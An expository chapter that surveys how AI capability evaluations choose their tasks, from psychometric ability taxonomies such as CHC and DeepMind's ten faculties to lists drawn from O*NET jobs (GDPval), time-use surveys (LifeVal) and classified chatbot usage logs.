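Here F is the person's level on a hidden factor, λᵢ (the *loading*) is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and eᵢ covers everything peculiar to the test, including luck. If the peculiar parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would have correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, and an analyst could calculate the loadings from the correlations alone. Ten tests have 45 correlations, which ten loadings on a single factor usually can't reproduce. Vocabulary and general knowledge, for instance, correlate more closely with each other than either does with pattern puzzles. The analyst then adds factors until the correlations left unexplained look like noise.

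The factors themselves correlate, so the analyst can repeat the procedure on them to get a higher level. Carroll did this with more than 460 sets of test results in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) and arrived at three levels. The bottom level contains *narrow* abilities, such as induction, associative memory and spatial scanning. The middle level groups these into *broad* abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and visual processing. The top level is one *general* ability. Cattell and Horn had already worked out a similar set of broad abilities, although Horn rejected the idea of a general ability. Psychologists merged the two models in the late 1990s, and the merged model now has around eighty narrow abilities.

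Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom, in *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory* (2019), object that CHC's scores for the broad abilities often add little to what the general score already predicts. Factor analysis also relies on differences between test-takers, so it can miss an ability that nearly everyone has. This matters more for machines than for people. Nearly every healthy adult can pick up in the afternoon a conversation that broke off in the morning, so a test of this would produce hardly any differences and no factor, even though a machine might fail it completely. The result also depends on the choice of tests, since a battery of puzzles can't reveal an ability to calm an angry customer.

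### Ten components at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turned CHC into a scoring scheme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". Kevin McGrew, who did much of the merging of the older models into CHC, is a co-author. The scheme has ten components, each worth 10 points.

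| Component | Examples of what the system has to do | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | answer common-sense questions; get top marks in American school exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | count the letters in a word; find the warranty period in a manual; write an essay | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | complete a pattern; work out what another person knows; plan a trip | 0 | 7 |
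| Working memory | reorder a list; answer questions about a long film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall a story after two days' worth of other experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses of a pencil in a minute; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | spot what is missing from a picture; rotate a shape; draw a diagram | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm; speak naturally | 0 | 6 |
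| Speed | copy text, do sums and react to signals quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Most points depend on passing a threshold. To test induction, Hendrycks and colleagues use two private sets of Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker finds the shape that completes a pattern. The system gets the puzzles once as pictures and once in words. For each version, it earns no points below the human median, one point from the median upwards, and two from the 90th percentile. For precise recall, it earns all four points if its rate of invented answers on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, is below 5%, and none otherwise.

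To test memory storage, the testers start a new session so that the system can't reread what they told it. They also switch off outside tools such as web search. One test presents a 3,000-word story and asks about its plot after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about "capability contortions", where a system uses one strength to hide a weakness. For example, a model with a long context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) can reread a whole project each time instead of remembering it. Rereading becomes expensive, and they expect it to fail on work that builds up over weeks.

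They name a matching CHC ability for most tests, but not for planning, which a travel assistant needs more than almost anything else on the list. Planning is worth one point out of 100. In one sample problem, the system must plan a 14-day trip to London, Bucharest and Reykjavik, with a set number of days in each city, a friend to meet in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and direct flights on only two of the three routes.

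At least 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 come from pictures and sound, which GPT-4 as Hendrycks and colleagues assessed it couldn't process, so a text-only comparison would have shown a smaller gain. The zero for memory storage is probably the more useful result, because a suite of popular benchmarks in knowledge, mathematics and reading would have missed it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total and recommend publishing the whole profile, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to store new memories.

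"A Definition of AGI" specifies tasks rather than a fixed dataset, and lets people grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition from going out of date with any one benchmark, but two graders may reach different totals for the same system. A score of 100% also requires mastery of every dimension in the scheme, which is more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Few university graduates are at the 90th percentile in pattern puzzles and also earn top marks in physics and psychology.

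The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are now out of date. GPT-5 earned two of four points for induction and none for adaptation, the ability to find an unstated rule from feedback and drop it when it changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate these tests to the ARC-AGI puzzles and to their interactive successor, ARC-AGI-3. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best contest entry on the second version of the puzzles scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, though only with a special test setup. The GPT-6.2 Astra result is better evidence about general-purpose systems, because the contest entry was built to solve these puzzles.

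### DeepMind's ten faculties

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded systems on performance and generality. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They placed the general-purpose chatbots of the time below these, at "emerging", which is about the level of an unskilled person. Applying the grades requires a list of tasks, which they left for later work.

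*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) provides a list of abilities based on brain imaging, laboratory experiments, computer models and studies of patients, as well as test scores. Studies of patients can reveal divisions between abilities that factor analysis would miss. People with amnesia, for example, can learn to read mirror-reversed words while forgetting the practice sessions, so learning a skill and remembering an event must be at least partly separate.

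Eight of the ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (which keep behaviour directed at a goal). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that use several basic faculties at once. Each faculty has one to three further levels below it. For example, metacognition divides into knowledge, monitoring and control, and monitoring includes confidence calibration and noticing one's own errors. Executive functions include planning and inhibitory control (the ability to hold back a habitual response).

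The evaluation has three stages. First, evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks for each of the ten faculties. The tasks should isolate particular abilities, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Second, people do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Third, the evaluators calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten percentages as a profile.

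For the human baseline, Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. They want the sample to include a wide range of people, but also to capture abilities that usually develop fully only in adulthood and through schooling. *Levels of AGI* uses skilled adults as its baseline, so "above the median" means something different in the two schemes.

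Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is also much harder than scoring above it on any one. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would manage it. If the scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, about one in eleven would. A system that does so matches half the sample on each faculty, but most people in the sample fall below the median on at least one.

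Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave speed, propensities and creativity out of their list of faculties. Speed matters to users, who would rather have an assistant book a flight in a minute than in six hours, but it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. They would record it across all the tasks instead. Propensities, such as a willingness to take risks, concern what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, and need separate tests. Creativity is hard to isolate because the quality of a truly novel product is a matter of opinion. The framework covers some of its ingredients under other headings, including world knowledge and the ability to switch between ways of thinking.

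Burnell and colleagues disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about tools. They would test a system with its built-in tools, because companies increasingly sell systems whose parts outsiders can't separate. They acknowledge that if a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures searching. They require at least that the human participants get the same tools, which makes the comparison fair but still doesn't make the test a measure of memory.

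### A competition to fill the missing tests

Five of the ten faculties had few good tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, therefore offered $200,000 for new ones. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced two $10,000 prizes for each of the five faculties and four grand prizes of $25,000. Submissions were open from 17 March to 16 April.

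One winning entry for executive functions was Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games that team member zxsimon describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, a player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes partway through. In the battle games, players aren't told which creatures beat which, and some variants reverse the pattern midway. Each game has a plain winning strategy, so a loss should indicate a particular weakness.

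Two of the losses look like poor flexibility and poor working memory, although zxsimon points out that a different prompt might have produced different play. In a farm game, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku put five days into a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then decided that it had to finish what it had started. In a battle game, the open model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn, then spent about the next ten turns rechecking worse ones, until the rules changed.

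Turn Bench falls well short of the protocol it was meant to serve. Its human baseline was five test players, who found the games trivial. zxsimon also concedes that a model that plays the farm games well may not do well at real work, and remains uneasy about calling what the models do "cognition".

The rest of the outcome is harder to judge. The opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* (nocode.tech) reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a benchmark of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, and that users of the forum Hacker News accused another winner of submitting AI-generated work. An AI-written entry could still contain a valid test, so the accusation is more relevant to the judging than to the benchmark. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) launched another Kaggle competition in November, this time on reliability. Prizes can quickly produce candidate tests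 for the five neglected faculties, but someone still has to show that each test isolates its faculty and then pay a representative sample of adults to take it.

### Where four lists agree

Two other lists cover similar ground. *AI Extenders* (2019), by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and the philosopher Karina Vold, lists 14 abilities: memory; sensorimotor interaction; visual processing; auditory processing; attention and search; planning; comprehension and expression; communication; emotion and self-control; navigation; learning and abstraction; quantitative and logical reasoning; mind modelling and social interaction; and metacognition. The list draws on human psychology, animal cognition and the subfields of AI, which explains why it includes navigation. Burden and colleagues chose four abilities from this list for the European Commission.

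The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The indicators are nine scales: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, the highest being human-like performance, and experts rate the best existing AI by comparing the evidence with a description of each level. They rated the technology of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. The ratings are out of date, but a ministry can understand them without knowing how to interpret scores on psychological tests such as Raven's matrices.

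| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Hernández-Orallo | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1 point, under reasoning | under executive functions | separate ability | within problem solving |
| Motor control | left out, except moving a pointer | under generation | sensorimotor interaction; navigation | manipulation; robotic intelligence |
| Creativity | no heading; some tests of fluency | left out, with parts elsewhere | no heading | separate scale |
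| Metacognition | no heading; a test for invented facts | separate faculty | separate ability | shared with critical thinking |
| Memory | 20 points for storage and retrieval, plus working memory | separate faculty | separate ability | shared with knowledge and learning |
| Social ability | spread out; 2 points for theory of mind | composite faculty | mind modelling; communication | separate scale |
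| Attention | within working memory | separate faculty | shared with search | no heading |
| Speed | 10 points | recorded across all tasks | no heading | no heading |

All four lists include vision, language, memory and some kind of reasoning. The lists share sources and people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent lists would be. Burnell and colleagues thank Hernández-Orallo for feedback, and he also wrote for the OECD project that led to the indicators.

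The lists differ partly because they serve different purposes. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of a system's sensors and limbs. The OECD wants to inform policy on work and education, so it has to consider robots. Metacognition probably has no heading in the CHC-based list because intelligence tests score answers and seldom measure how sure the test-taker is. For a travel assistant about to make a non-refundable purchase, an accurate sense of its own certainty may matter more than a slightly better answer.

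A test of human ability can measure something different when a machine takes it. To test creativity, Hendrycks and colleagues ask for as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute. A person who lists thirty has searched memory quickly and widely, but a language model can write thirty in a few seconds. Its count mostly reflects how fast it generates text, so a grader has to rely on the originality of the ideas instead.

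### Do human abilities fit machines?

The argument for these lists is that human cognition is the only general intelligence anyone has been able to study, and psychologists have already divided it into parts they know how to test. A list based on those parts doesn't depend on which benchmarks exist, so it can expose gaps. Such lists have shown that GPT-4 and GPT-5 lack long-term memory, and that there are too few tests for five of the faculties on DeepMind's list.

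Abilities that are correlated in people need not be correlated in machines. A school can test a child for an hour and predict much about the next few years, because children who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on others. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would suggest brain damage in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that fluid reasoning strongly predicts people's other scores but that this "does not necessarily hold for AI systems". They give every component the same weight because they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine. They also decline to treat Raven's matrices as a measure of overall intelligence.

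This reply deals with the relations between components, but the same doubt applies within each component. The narrow abilities under "on-the-spot reasoning" are grouped mainly because people's scores on them correlate or because they seem to belong together. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, half for induction and none for adaptation. Its total of 7 out of 10 therefore predicts little about any particular kind of reasoning, and evaluators would do better to report the narrow scores. Researchers study the separate question of whether AI systems' scores form groups of their own by applying factor analysis to models instead of people.

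Machines also have abilities that people lack. A person takes in text by seeing it, hearing it or feeling it in braille, whereas a language model receives it directly as numbered tokens. Burnell and colleagues therefore include "text perception" in their list, although it isn't a basic human ability. They reason that it amounts to an easier kind of reading, with no need to pick out letters on a page, so an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it in print. People and models can be compared on this ability because both end up with the same text, but there is no human score for lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Burnell and colleagues mention lidar and the direct generation of images as abilities that a later version will have to include, and call the present list a starting point.

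A third difficulty is that a system may match human performance without using human-like mechanisms. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) examines Centaur, a language model that its makers trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments and proposed as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. On one standard decision task, other models that had received only a description of the task's structure predicted human choices about as well as Centaur did. Da Pelo and colleagues call inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like output an "ascription fallacy". Burnell and colleagues avoid that inference by limiting their taxonomy to what a system accomplishes and taking no position on how it does so.

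That answer is consistent, but it gives up some of what made the human list attractive. Psychologists can say what a low planning score means for a person's working life because they have compared many people's test results with what those people went on to do. If machines solve the same puzzles by other means, those findings don't carry over, and researchers have to collect new evidence. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with complicated dealings between people, but they say the empirical work to confirm these links has yet to be done. A simple test for the travel assistant would be to give several models the three-city puzzle, have the same models book real trips with several connections, and check whether the models rank in the same order on both.

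## Lists taken from work, daily life and records of AI use

A designer can start from records of what people do instead of a list of human abilities. A travel company considering an assistant, for example, wants to know how it handles real bookings, which a list of abilities doesn't include. Evaluators have built task lists from catalogues of jobs kept by labour departments, time-use diaries collected by statistical offices, and logs of user requests held by AI companies.

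### How O\*NET divides a job

The US Department of Labor sponsors O\*NET, a database of occupations. Its most specific entries are about 19,500 task statements, each attached to one occupation. Travel agents, for example, ask customers where and when they want to go, calculate what the trip will cost, and book the transport and hotels. O\*NET separately lists work activities that many occupations share, at three levels: more than 2,000 detailed activities, about 330 intermediate ones and 41 general ones, such as "getting information". A designer can therefore choose a level of detail without inventing the categories.

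Workers and occupational experts also rate the tasks. *Relevance* is the share of people in the occupation who do the task at all, *importance* is how much the task matters to the job, and *frequency* is how often they do it. A designer can use these ratings to separate a travel agent's daily tasks from those that most travel agents do once a year.

An O\*NET statement only names a task, so someone still has to write the task instances. For example, "Calculate what the trip will cost" doesn't specify a customer, the fares or a rule for deciding whether the answer is right.

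### From GDP to 44 occupations

The best-known benchmark built on O\*NET is OpenAI's GDPval, named after gross domestic product (GDP). Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how they chose its contents:

1. They kept every sector that contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Nine sectors qualified: real estate, government, manufacturing, professional and technical services, health care, finance and insurance, retail, wholesale, and information.
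2. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs most of its members.
3. They had a language model, GPT-4o, label every O\*NET task of an occupation as digital or non-digital, and kept the occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total.
4. In each sector, they took the five remaining occupations with the highest total wages.
5. They recruited professionals to write at least 30 tasks for each occupation.

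The published list covers 44 occupations in nine sectors, with five occupations in each sector except retail, which has four. There are 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI has released 220 of them, five per occupation.

The 60% rule uses a weighted average. If task *j* has weight wⱼ, based on its O\*NET ratings, and dⱼ is 1 for a digital task and 0 for any other, the digital share is Σwⱼdⱼ / Σwⱼ. Suppose a job consists of writing reports (weight 5), answering customers' emails (4) and moving stock (6). Its digital share is 9/15, or exactly 60%, so it qualifies. If moving stock had a weight of 7, the share would be 56% and the benchmark would exclude the whole occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues checked the labels against an established economic classification of work. As expected, the digital share rose with non-routine mental work and fell with routine and manual work. The choice of 60% as the threshold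 has less support, and OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes it as a starting point for the first version.

Ranking by total wages favours large occupations as well as well-paid ones. Three million people earning $40,000 a year outrank 50,000 people earning $400,000, because their total pay is six times as high. Customer service representatives therefore appear on the list along with lawyers and financial managers. Some of the other results look odd. The rule that assigns each occupation to a single sector puts general and operations managers under retail and supervisors of office staff under health care. The list includes private detectives but no teachers or travel agents. The closest occupation to the travel assistant's job is probably the concierge.

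The task writers needed at least four years' experience in the occupation, and they averaged 14. They based each task on real work and matched it to O\*NET's statements, so that the tasks together would cover most of the occupation's work activities. A typical task includes some reference files and a request for a product such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan. The tasks would take a professional seven hours on average.

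### Work that the rules leave out

Patwardhan and colleagues designed GDPval to exclude physical work and tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge (know-how people pick up on the job and rarely write down), personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. For each task, the system gets all the information at the start and hands in one product. In an additional experiment, models did worse when the request contained less context.

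These exclusions remove more from some occupations than from others. Registered nursing passed the 60% test even though nurses spend much of their day with patients. OpenAI counts a task as knowledge work if it doesn't require physical action, so talking to patients presumably helped nursing qualify. The rule against communication then removed those conversations from the benchmark, leaving mainly paperwork. Conversations with clients are also missing from legal work. In OpenAI's own example, a lawyer has to talk to a client before deciding that a brief is the right approach, but GDPval starts after that decision. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* adds that self-contained projects also leave out meetings and the slow work of earning a client's trust.

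Professionals from the same occupation score the work by comparing two unlabelled products, one by a model and one by a human expert, and deciding which is better. A comparison takes them over an hour on average, and two graders agree 71% of the time. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard reports both a win rate and a rate of wins plus ties. A model with 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses scores 40% on the first and 60% on the second.

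In September 2025, the best model on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Its announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 included no GDPval score (EconoTimes, 2026).

The testing company Artificial Analysis now runs its own version on the 220 public tasks. According to its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, models get a browser and a command line, and blind comparisons of the work they produce give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fixes the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. The scale has no maximum, so it can keep separating models after they overtake the human experts. But because its reference point is another model, a rating alone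 doesn't show how the work compares with a professional's.

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, draws on freelance work. Its 240 projects come from 23 categories of the freelance platform Upwork, including architecture, animation and game development. Freelancers had completed each project for a fee, taking almost 29 hours on average. In October 2025 the best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept on 2.5% of the projects, a month after Claude Opus 4.1 had matched professionals on nearly half of GDPval. Both figures are old, but at the time they gave opposite impressions of whether AI could do remote knowledge work. Part of the gap comes from scoring, since a product can tie with an expert's and still fail to meet a client's brief. The rest presumably comes from the choice of work, because the freelance projects are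 longer than GDPval's tasks and rely much more on images, sound and three-dimensional models.

### Tasks outside paid work

People earn no wage for tasks they do for themselves, such as finding a nursery place or comparing health insurance, so wages can't be used to rank these tasks. Time-use surveys do cover them. In the American Time Use Survey, respondents account for a full 24 hours, and statisticians sort each activity into a detailed classification. The Multinational Time Use Study makes time-use diaries from 25 countries comparable.

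In *LifeVal*, Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) started from these two surveys to build OpenAI's benchmark for personal tasks. They merged similar activities, such as medical care for adults and for children, and dropped paid work because GDPval covers it. They considered weighting the remaining activities by hours but decided against it. Such weighting would favor sleeping and eating, which a digital assistant can't do for anyone, over filing a tax return, which takes a few hours a year but can be expensive to get wrong.

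Yang and colleagues asked people to imagine a perfect digital assistant that knows their preferences, gives flawless advice and carries out digital tasks, but can't do physical work. For up to 30 activities each, respondents gave the most they would have paid for its help over the whole of 2025. OpenAI's announcement put the number of respondents at 3,995. The paper reports 3,837 completed surveys, of which Yang and colleagues kept only the 1,826 from people who passed all five checks of attention and understanding. That leaves at most about 370 answers per activity on average.

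The target number of tasks for each activity was its share of the total estimated value, multiplied by 800 and rounded down. An activity therefore needed at least one eight-hundredth of the total, or a little over $2 billion a year, to get one task. The 148 activities that qualified had a combined target of 702 tasks and were worth about $1.7 trillion a year in total.

| Group of activities | Estimated US value per year | Share of total |
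|---|---|---|
| Household activities and services | $505 billion | 29% |
| Caring for and helping others | $329 billion | 19% |
| Personal care, including health services and banking | $239 billion | 14% |
| Education | $190 billion | 11% |
| Consumer purchases | $81 billion | 5% |
| Government services and civic duties | $46 billion | 3% |
| Travelling | $28 billion | 2% |
| Eating and drinking | $3 billion | under 1% |

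Yang and colleagues lowered every answer above an activity's 95th percentile to that percentile, so that a few absurdly large sums would not distort these averages. This also erases needs that are rare and serious. Suppose that four people in 100 would each pay $10,000 for help with adopting a child, and the other 96 would pay nothing. The plain average is $400, but the 95th percentile is zero, so the corrected average is zero and adoption gets no task.

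Yang and colleagues compared their ranking with household spending, wages in related occupations and how people feel during each activity. These measures explained only about 40% of the variation in willingness to pay. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the survey captures something the other measures miss, such as the long-term importance of managing one's finances. The unexplained variation could also be noise in the answers, since few people have had to put a price on a perfect assistant before.

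### What LifeVal found and what OpenAI has kept private

The finished benchmark has 169 tasks, about a quarter of the combined target. If they cover all 148 activities, at least 127 activities have only one task each, so the set can't closely reflect the survey's dollar values or support a separate score for each activity.

The tasks are unusually personal. Each writer had to have done the task several times in real life and lived with the results for more than a year. Writers shared their ChatGPT history, with identifying details removed, and wrote a rubric (a list of scoring criteria) for their own case. Even "What should I have for dinner?", which has no correct answer in general, can have one for a person whose tastes and recent meals are on record. The system works on simulated websites, and a grading model checks both its answer and what changed on the sites. An attempt scores zero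 if the system gets information through a site's internal interfaces, which a real site would be unlikely to expose.

PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, gives scores extracted from OpenAI's charts. At the second-highest reasoning setting, the score rose from 49.3% for GPT-5.2 to 73.0% for GPT-5.4, and then more slowly to 77.4% for GPT-5.5, 80.0% for GPT-5.6 and 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra. At the highest setting, GPT-5.6 scored 82.6% at an estimated cost of $9.65 per attempt, and GPT-6 Astra scored 82.5% at $20.04. These are average rubric scores that include partial credit, so 80.6% is not the share of errands the model finished.

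Yang and colleagues found a specific weakness in the models, so the slowdown after GPT-5.4 may not mean that the benchmark is nearly saturated. Models met 55.8% of the criteria that depended on personal facts when those facts were supplied with the task, but only 41.5% when the researchers moved the facts into old conversations. They met 33.3% of the criteria for which writers had marked a past conversation as the only source. Even that figure may overstate how well the models search a user's history, because in every success the researchers examined, the fact was also available elsewhere or the model could guess it from a conversation's title.

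OpenAI has tested only its own models. PyTorchKR found no public release of the tasks or the simulated websites, so outsiders can't repeat the test or run a competitor's model on it. The paper, published a few days after the announcement, explains the grading but doesn't mention a release. OpenAI also used LifeVal over the past year to decide what to improve, which makes the rise from 49% to 81% weaker evidence of improvement on errands outside the benchmark. The main grader was a version of GPT-5.6, which belongs to the same family as the models it graded. On a sample of 30 attempts by GPT-5.5, its average grade was within a point of the human graders' average, which is somewhat reassuring. The survey was in English and covered only US residents. PyTorchKR notes that the published examples include an application for food assistance in Texas, and doubts that the scores apply to Korean public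 services.

### Sorting millions of conversations

AI companies have a third kind of record, the requests that users make. Someone has to sort a log of a billion messages to turn it into a list of task families. Since nobody can read that many private conversations, the companies use a language model as the *classifier*.

The simplest procedure starts with a fixed list of categories. Researchers draw a random sample of conversations, remove identifying details, and instruct a classifier to pick the best match for each one from the list. They count the labels to get each category's share of use. To check the classifier, they have people label a smaller set of conversations and see how often their labels match the classifier's.

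Even a good classifier can greatly overestimate the share of a rare category. Suppose 1% of conversations concern travel bookings, and the classifier recognises 90% of these but also gives the travel label to 2% of all other conversations. It will report a share of 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%, which is nearly three times the true figure. About two-thirds of the conversations labelled as travel will be about something else. If the researchers know both error rates, they can correct the share, but they still can't tell which conversations were wrongly labelled. An evaluator who wants to build test items from the conversations labelled as travel therefore needs a person to check them.

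*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, applied this procedure to about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans. The classifier picked one of 24 categories for a message after reading the messages just before it. The researchers then combined the categories into seven topics, three of which (practical guidance, seeking information and writing) made up nearly 80% of use. Computer programming accounted for 4.2%. About two-thirds of the writing requests asked the model to edit, translate or comment on text the user supplied.

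The researchers also sorted messages by what the user wanted. They labelled 49% as asking (for information or advice), 40% as doing (producing something such as an email or a program) and 11% as expressing. The same message can be "writing" in one scheme and "doing" in the other, so anyone who draws task families from a log still has to choose how to classify the messages.

Anthropic's Economic Index uses O\*NET's task statements as its categories. In the first edition, *Which Economic Tasks Are Performed with AI?* (2025), Kunal Handa and colleagues matched conversations with Claude to these statements. A classifier can't compare every conversation with 19,500 statements at once, so they arranged the statements in a tree, and the classifier chose a broad branch, then narrower ones, until it reached a single task. About 37% of the conversations matched tasks from computing and mathematical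 occupations, which employ 3.4% of American workers. For the January 2026 edition, Claude also answered questions about each conversation, including whether it was for work, study or personal use, how complex the task was and whether the attempt succeeded.

Anthropic's 37% and OpenAI's 4.2% come from somewhat different categories, but the main reason for the gap is probably that programmers make up a much larger share of Claude's users. An evaluator who took the task list from one company's logs would get a benchmark fitted to that company's customers. Matching requests to occupations also hides who is asking. A student fixing a homework program looks like a software developer, and someone asking about a sore knee looks like a doctor.

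Anthropic also has a method that doesn't need a list in advance. A model summarises each conversation, a second program converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups them. A model then names each group. This method can find uses that nobody thought to list, but the researchers still choose the number of groups, and so how broad the groups are.

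### Six capabilities, and the benchmarks that match them

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, derived a list of capabilities from records of use. They started from a study of more than 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, which had picked six O\*NET activities per occupation and identified those that ChatGPT could help an average worker finish in half the time. Miller and Tang each sorted these activities by theme, then discussed their groupings until they agreed on six capabilities: summarisation, technical assistance, reviewing work, data structuring, generation and information retrieval.

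The two researchers then used Anthropic's data on more than four million prompts. They assigned at least one of the six capabilities to each of the 100 most frequent tasks, which made up just over half of all use. They also wrote a sample prompt for every pairing to check that a user might plausibly ask for it. This shows that the categories are usable, but it isn't a demanding test. "Generation" and "information retrieval" are broad enough to fit almost any request for text, and the people who invented the categories also did the matching.

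Miller and Tang collected the 19 benchmarks that developers reported with their models, including school-style exams, mathematics contests and coding problems. They judged whether each one has prompts that resemble real requests, has a clear standard of correctness, rewards clear answers, covers a wide range of content, and measures time or effort saved. They found a suitable benchmark for only four of the six capabilities. None of the 19 focuses on commenting on a user's own draft, although the ChatGPT study found that people often bring their own text to be improved. The University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI* recommends a separate benchmark for each capability, testing in back-and-forth dialogue, and human judges for subjective tasks such as reviewing work.

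The six capabilities also show how quickly a list drawn from use can become outdated. They came first from a rating of what GPT-3.5 could speed up, and then from a log of conversations from around the start of 2025. Both sources contain mostly things a chatbot of the time could do, so no category covers acting on a computer. A travel assistant's search for flights would fit under information retrieval, but paying for the ticket wouldn't fit any category.

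### One trip in four records

The travel assistant's job has a different rank in each kind of record.

| Record | What it counts | Place of booking a trip | What it undercounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | pay multiplied by number of workers | no travel agents among GDPval's 44 occupations | unpaid work |
| Time diaries | hours | small, because the journey takes far longer than the booking | short tasks with large consequences |
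| Willingness to pay | stated dollars | part of a group worth 2% of LifeVal's total | needs of people with little money |
| Usage logs | requests | mostly advice, if users don't trust the system to pay | tasks nobody has thought of delegating |

Wages are a biased measure of how much work benefits others. Besides favouring well-paid jobs, they depend on how many people can do a job and how strong their bargaining position is. Care is the clearest case, since a parent looking after a child adds nothing to total wages and a nursery worker adds little. Yet LifeVal's respondents valued help with caring for others at $329 billion a year.

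Willingness to pay corrects for this but depends on income. If a family that needs food assistance offers $20 for help with the application and a wealthy household offers $500 for help with redecorating, redecorating counts 25 times as much. Yang and colleagues recruited people across the income distribution, which includes poorer people in the survey but doesn't adjust for their having less to spend. They acknowledge that the answers also depend on how the question is framed and what respondents imagine such an assistant could do.

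Logs at least record behaviour instead of guesses. But people request what they expect a system to do well, and they stop requesting what it got wrong. If an assistant handled hotel bookings badly last year, its log will contain few hotel bookings this year, and a benchmark built from the log will barely test whether the problem has been fixed. Patwardhan and colleagues also call usage a lagging indicator because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy after they became available. A log is therefore good evidence of what today's users would notice if a new model got worse, but a designer deciding which new abilities to test needs a source that doesn't depend on adoption.

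### Following the frontier or sampling the economy

SemiAnalysis, a company that sells research on chips and AI, rejects the use of occupational lists to measure the best models. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can earn a high return on the most capable systems, instead of spreading evenly across the economy. If they are right, a benchmark based on shares of GDP or on O\*NET draws many of its tasks from the wrong sectors. They also consider GDPval's tasks out of date, because OpenAI designed them before agents were in common use.

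Their benchmark, GDPx, covers 11 domains: chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing AI research), hardware design, materials science, alignment and software engineering. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. Government and real estate are whole sectors in GDPval and together account for ten of its 44 occupations.

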